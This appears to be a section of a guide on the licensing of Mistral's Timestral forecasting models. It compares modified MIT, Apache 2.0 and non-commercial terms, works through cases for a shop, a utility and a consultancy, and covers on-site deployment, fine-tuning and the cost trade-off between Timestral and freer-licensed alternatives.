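The factory should read a model's licence before it runs a backtest, because some licences restrict testing as well as regular use. Le Fil IA's *Mistral AI lance Timestral, une famille de modèles de prévision* (2026) reports that Timestral's weights come under a "modified MIT" licence. MIT is among the shortest and most permissive software licences, but a developer who modifies it can add any condition. The wording of Timestral's licence is unconfirmed, including whether it has a revenue limit. A company therefore has to read the licence file published with the weights on Hugging Face, and Mistral's earlier modified MIT releases show which clauses to look for.

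### What Mistral added to the MIT licence in 2025

The standard MIT licence lets anyone use, copy, modify, publish and sell the software, provided every copy includes the copyright notice and the licence text. The software comes with no warranty.

Mistral's *Modified MIT License* (2025), which covers the coding model Devstral 2, grants the same rights over a model's weights and documentation. However, nobody may exercise them if their company's global consolidated revenue was above $20 million in the preceding month, equivalent to $240 million a year.

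The limit also applies to a person's employer. Read literally, the licence bars an engineer at a large utility from trying the model at home, even for a private project. It has no exemption for research or evaluation, so the utility would need Mistral's permission just to run a backtest.

The licence also covers derivatives, whoever makes them. If a small firm fine-tunes the model and publishes the result, a large company still can't use the fine-tuned version under this licence.

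Because the test is monthly, a company can lose permission to use the model and later regain it. A retailer that earns $15 million in most months and $30 million in December would have to stop using the model in January and could start again in February. The clause refers to "consolidated" revenue, which normally includes a company's subsidiaries. It doesn't mention parent companies, so a small factory owned by a large group should ask a lawyer or Mistral which revenue counts.

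A company above the limit can ask Mistral for a commercial licence, which Mistral may refuse, or use the model on Mistral's hosted services.

Mistral chooses a licence for each model, so its other releases are only a rough guide to Timestral's terms. On the model card for Medium 3.5, a language model, Mistral describes another modified MIT licence that allows commercial use "with exceptions for companies with large revenue". The Decoder's *Mistral's new flagship Medium 3.5 folds chat, reasoning and code* contrasts this with Mistral Large 3 and Small 4, whose Apache 2.0 licence has no such exceptions. Mistral's *Model weights* page lists tighter terms for some older models, including a "Non-Production" licence for Codestral and a research licence for Mistral Large.

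Other developers use the same label for milder terms. The modified MIT licence of Kimi K2, a language model from the Chinese company Moonshot, also has a threshold of $20 million in monthly revenue, but a company above it only has to display the name "Kimi K2" in the commercial products that use the model (quoted in Willison, 2026, *7 posts tagged “janky-licenses”*).

Both of Mistral's precedents restrict large companies, so Timestral may not be free for them to use. The precedents don't establish whether Timestral has a threshold or what it would be.

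### Code and weights may have different licences

Running Timestral requires the weights from Hugging Face and the inference code from GitHub. The Devstral 2 licence covers only weights and documentation. Mistral's older inference library is under the Apache 2.0 licence, according to Star History's *mistralai/mistral-inference* (2026). A permissive licence on Timestral's GitHub page may therefore not cover the weights.

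Sometimes a model's files don't make clear whether its licence covers the weights. The model cards for Kronos, another forecasting model, name the MIT licence and link to the licence in the code repository, but the weight repositories have no licence file of their own. In the discussion *Licence clarification for exact Kronos-small and Kronos-Tokenizer-base artifacts*, a user asked the developers to confirm in writing that the licence covers the weights.

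Timestral users should check the code's licence and the licence for their chosen model size, then save both with the date and version number. In a survey of model licences, IntuitionLabs recommends checking the exact version a company plans to deploy, because terms change between releases.

### Open weights and open source

Timestral has open weights, meaning that anyone can download the trained parameters. Open source usually promises more, both in what the developer publishes and in who may use it. Here is what is public:

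| Part | Status |
|---|---|
| Weights of all four models | Public |
| Inference code | Public |
| Architecture and training loss | Described in the technical report |
| Training code | No release announced |
| Generators of the synthetic series | Named by type, not released |
| Real series used in post-training | Not listed |

The public parts let users run and inspect the models, and keep a working copy even if Mistral withdraws them. But nobody outside Mistral can retrain the models from scratch or check whether the training data include a particular company's readings.

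A permissive licence doesn't fill these gaps. The European Open Source AI Index covers each part of a model separately, and its entry *Mistral Large 3* records an Apache 2.0 licence but no information on the pretraining data. TempoPFN is more open because its generators and training code are public.

The licence may also not be open source. The Open Source Initiative's definition, the most widely used, doesn't allow a licence to discriminate against persons or groups. The Devstral 2 licence doesn't qualify because its revenue limit excludes large companies, although Mistral calls the modified MIT terms of Medium 3.5 an "open-source license". Willison calls such licences "janky" for this reason. A company whose purchasing rules automatically approve open-source software needs to review a modified MIT licence separately.

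### The licences of the other forecasting models

Le Fil IA lists Chronos-2 and Toto 2.0 under Apache 2.0 and TimesFM-3 under non-commercial terms. MarkTechPost's *Google AI Releases TimesFM-3* adds that TimesFM-3's weights can't be used in production and that the older TimesFM-2.5 is under Apache 2.0. The two reports aren't fully independent, because Le Fil IA's AI agents based its article on a MarkTechPost article. No human read Le Fil IA's article before it was published.

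Cohen, Khwaja and colleagues released the first Toto model under Apache 2.0 (*This Time is Different*, 2025), so Toto 2.0 plausibly has the same licence. IBM's *Granite-TimeSeries-TTM-R2 Model Card* lists Apache 2.0 as the licence for the second version of Tiny Time Mixers.

| Model | Licence of the weights | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Timestral | Modified MIT, clauses unconfirmed | Le Fil IA |
| Chronos-2 | Apache 2.0 | Le Fil IA |
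| Toto 2.0 | Apache 2.0 | Le Fil IA |
| TimesFM-3 | Non-commercial, non-production | MarkTechPost |
| TimesFM-2.5 | Apache 2.0 | MarkTechPost |
| Granite TTM-R2 | Apache 2.0 | IBM's model card |
| Granite PatchTST-FM-r2 | "Commercial-friendly", exact licence unconfirmed | Title of IBM's announcement |
| t0-gamma | Unconfirmed | – |
| TiRex-2 | Unconfirmed | – |

Apache 2.0 allows commercial use by companies of any size. Anyone who passes the model on must include the licence, keep the existing notices and mark the files they changed. Unlike the MIT licence, Apache 2.0 includes an explicit patent licence from the contributors. A user loses that patent licence if they sue anyone claiming that the software infringes a patent.

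Whatever the licence of TiRex-2's free weights turns out to be, it may not cover the features of NXAI's Pro version.

### A shop, a utility and a consultancy

The table applies the Devstral 2 licence, a modified MIT licence, to three hypothetical cases: a small shop forecasting its own umbrella sales, a utility with $500 million in monthly revenue forecasting its customers' demand, and the same utility hiring a consultancy with $2 million in monthly revenue to run the model. The answers hold for Timestral only if its licence has the same clauses.

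| Use | Apache 2.0 | Modified MIT, as for Devstral 2 | TimesFM-3's reported terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| The shop forecasts its sales | Allowed | Allowed | Barred |
| The utility runs the model itself | Allowed | Needs a commercial licence | Barred |
| The consultancy runs the model on its own server and delivers forecasts | Allowed | Probably allowed | Barred |
| The consultancy installs the model at the utility | Allowed | The utility needs a commercial licence | Barred |

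Non-commercial terms exclude small companies like the shop as well as large ones. Ordering stock from a forecast is part of running a business, even if the shop never sells the forecast. Under the Devstral 2 text, the shop could use the model freely and even sell copies of it.

The consultancy's case is the least certain. When the consultancy runs the model on its own server, it is the one exercising the rights, and its revenue is below the limit. The utility receives only forecasts, and the licence doesn't mention forecasts or clients. But Mistral could argue that the utility is using the model through a contractor, so the consultancy should get Mistral's written agreement before it signs a long contract. A large consultancy would exceed the revenue limit itself.

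If the model is installed at the utility, the revenue limit very likely applies, because the utility would be running its own copy and the limit also covers copies from a third party. This is a problem for companies with confidential data. The utility can probably avoid the limit by having the consultancy run the model, but it would then have to send the consultancy its meter readings. Keeping them on site requires a commercial licence.

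Kimi K2's terms would let the utility run the model itself and, at most, require it to display the model's name in its commercial products. A large company therefore can't tell from the words "modified MIT" on a download page whether it may run a model itself.

### Running Timestral on site

When the factory runs Timestral on its own server, its meter readings and production schedule stay in the building. It pays Mistral nothing per forecast, and an internet failure or a change to an online service doesn't stop the forecasts. A model that passed the backtest also stays the same until the factory replaces it.

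Some plants keep their control systems on a network with no internet connection. Timestral can work there, but someone has to carry in the weights, the inference code, PyTorch and the other libraries it needs. The staff should first test the installation on a machine with its network cable unplugged, because software often tries to download missing files the first time it runs. Mistral's published speeds come from a compiled mode that normally needs a C++ compiler on the server. Without one, the forecasts may still run, but more slowly.

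Isolation also complicates the choice of covariates. Weather forecasts come from outside, so the plant needs a safe way to import a small file every day. If the import fails, the plant should mark the weather data as missing or run the forecast without it, rather than reuse yesterday's file under today's date.

A factory that runs a model locally is responsible for faults. Under both the MIT and Apache licences, the developer gives no warranty, so the factory would bear the loss if a bad forecast led it to buy too little electricity. A commercial contract can add support, and possibly some liability. With the hosted services that Mistral offers to companies above the Devstral 2 limit, Mistral does some of the maintenance, but the data would leave the site.

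### Fine-tuning with and without Mistral Forge

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights by continuing its training on the user's own data. Mistral offers this for Timestral through Mistral Forge, its service for adapting models to a customer's field, and the work can take place on the customer's premises or in an isolated network. A company considering Forge should ask who owns the adapted weights, whether it may keep using them after the contract ends, and whether the contract replaces any revenue limit in the public licence.

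Users can also fine-tune Timestral without Forge if the licence allows modifications, as the Devstral 2 text does for companies below the limit. Mistral hasn't announced a release of its training code, but an engineer who knows PyTorch can write a simple version:

1. Cut the history into examples, each with 2,048 readings and the 96 that followed.
2. Run the network on the readings with three prediction tokens, as in an ordinary forecast.
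3. Compare the 21 quantiles with the outcomes using the pinball loss, on the rescaled values.
4. Adjust the parameters slightly and repeat, stopping when the error on a later, separate period no longer falls.

This doesn't require Decoupled Horizon Forecasting. Starting from one point per example wastes some computation, which is acceptable in a short fine-tuning run. With a common optimiser such as Adam in 32-bit precision, the parameters and the optimiser's records take 16 bytes per parameter, or about 3.3 GB for Timestral-209M, plus memory for the intermediate results.

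The amount of data is a bigger obstacle. A year of readings from one meter gives 343 day-ahead examples that start at midnight and have a full context, and their contexts overlap heavily. A network with 209 million parameters can memorise those days without learning anything useful about the next one. The company with 3,000 meters would have about a million examples, which is far better for training. With fewer examples, it is safer to train only the quantile head.

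Even with enough data, fine-tuning can make some forecasts worse, as Stein found with Chronos-2. The factory should first try easier changes that don't alter the weights, such as a longer context, a production schedule or wider intervals. A company with many series could also train a small separate model to correct Timestral's errors, as Si Salem and colleagues did with their covariate adapter for other models. Under a licence like Devstral 2's, this may still count as a "combined work", so a large company can't rely on a separate model to avoid the revenue limit.

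### When a freer licence is worth a larger error

A small company probably won't need to consider the licence when choosing between Timestral and Chronos-2, because it could use Timestral even under the Devstral 2 terms. For a company near a revenue limit, expected growth also matters. A company with $18 million in monthly revenue, growing 10% a year, would pass a $20 million limit after about 13 months and would then need a commercial licence or another model.

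For a company already above a limit, the choice between Timestral and Chronos-2 depends on how much its forecast errors cost. On GIFT-Eval, Chronos-2's CRPS is 8.8% higher than Timestral-209M's. If errors cost the factory €50 a day with Timestral, they would cost about €1,600 more a year with Chronos-2. If the factory belongs to a large group that needs a commercial licence, a lawyer's review and the licence fee could easily exceed that, which would make Chronos-2 the better choice. For a utility whose forecast errors cost €5 million a year, the same 8.8% would add €440,000 a year, which is a good reason to negotiate with Mistral.

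These amounts apply only if the benchmark gap holds for the company's own data. A large utility can start by testing Chronos-2, which needs no special permission, and ask Mistral for the right to evaluate Timestral on the same dates. If Timestral's advantage is 1% or 2%, Chronos-2's freer licence is probably worth more, because the utility also avoids the risk that Mistral will raise the price or refuse to renew the agreement.

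The licence of t0-gamma is also worth checking, for the same reason. The model's CRPS on GIFT-Eval is only 1.3% higher than Timestral-209M's, a difference that would cost the factory about €245 a year. If t0-gamma's terms are less restrictive, the factory could avoid a negotiation for that small sum.

A company that chooses Timestral under a conditional licence can limit its dependence on the model by keeping a second one ready. Both models need the same history, schedule and test dates, so the extra work is mainly writing a small program to convert the inputs and outputs. Running Chronos-2 alongside Timestral once a week would show how a forced switch would affect the forecasts.
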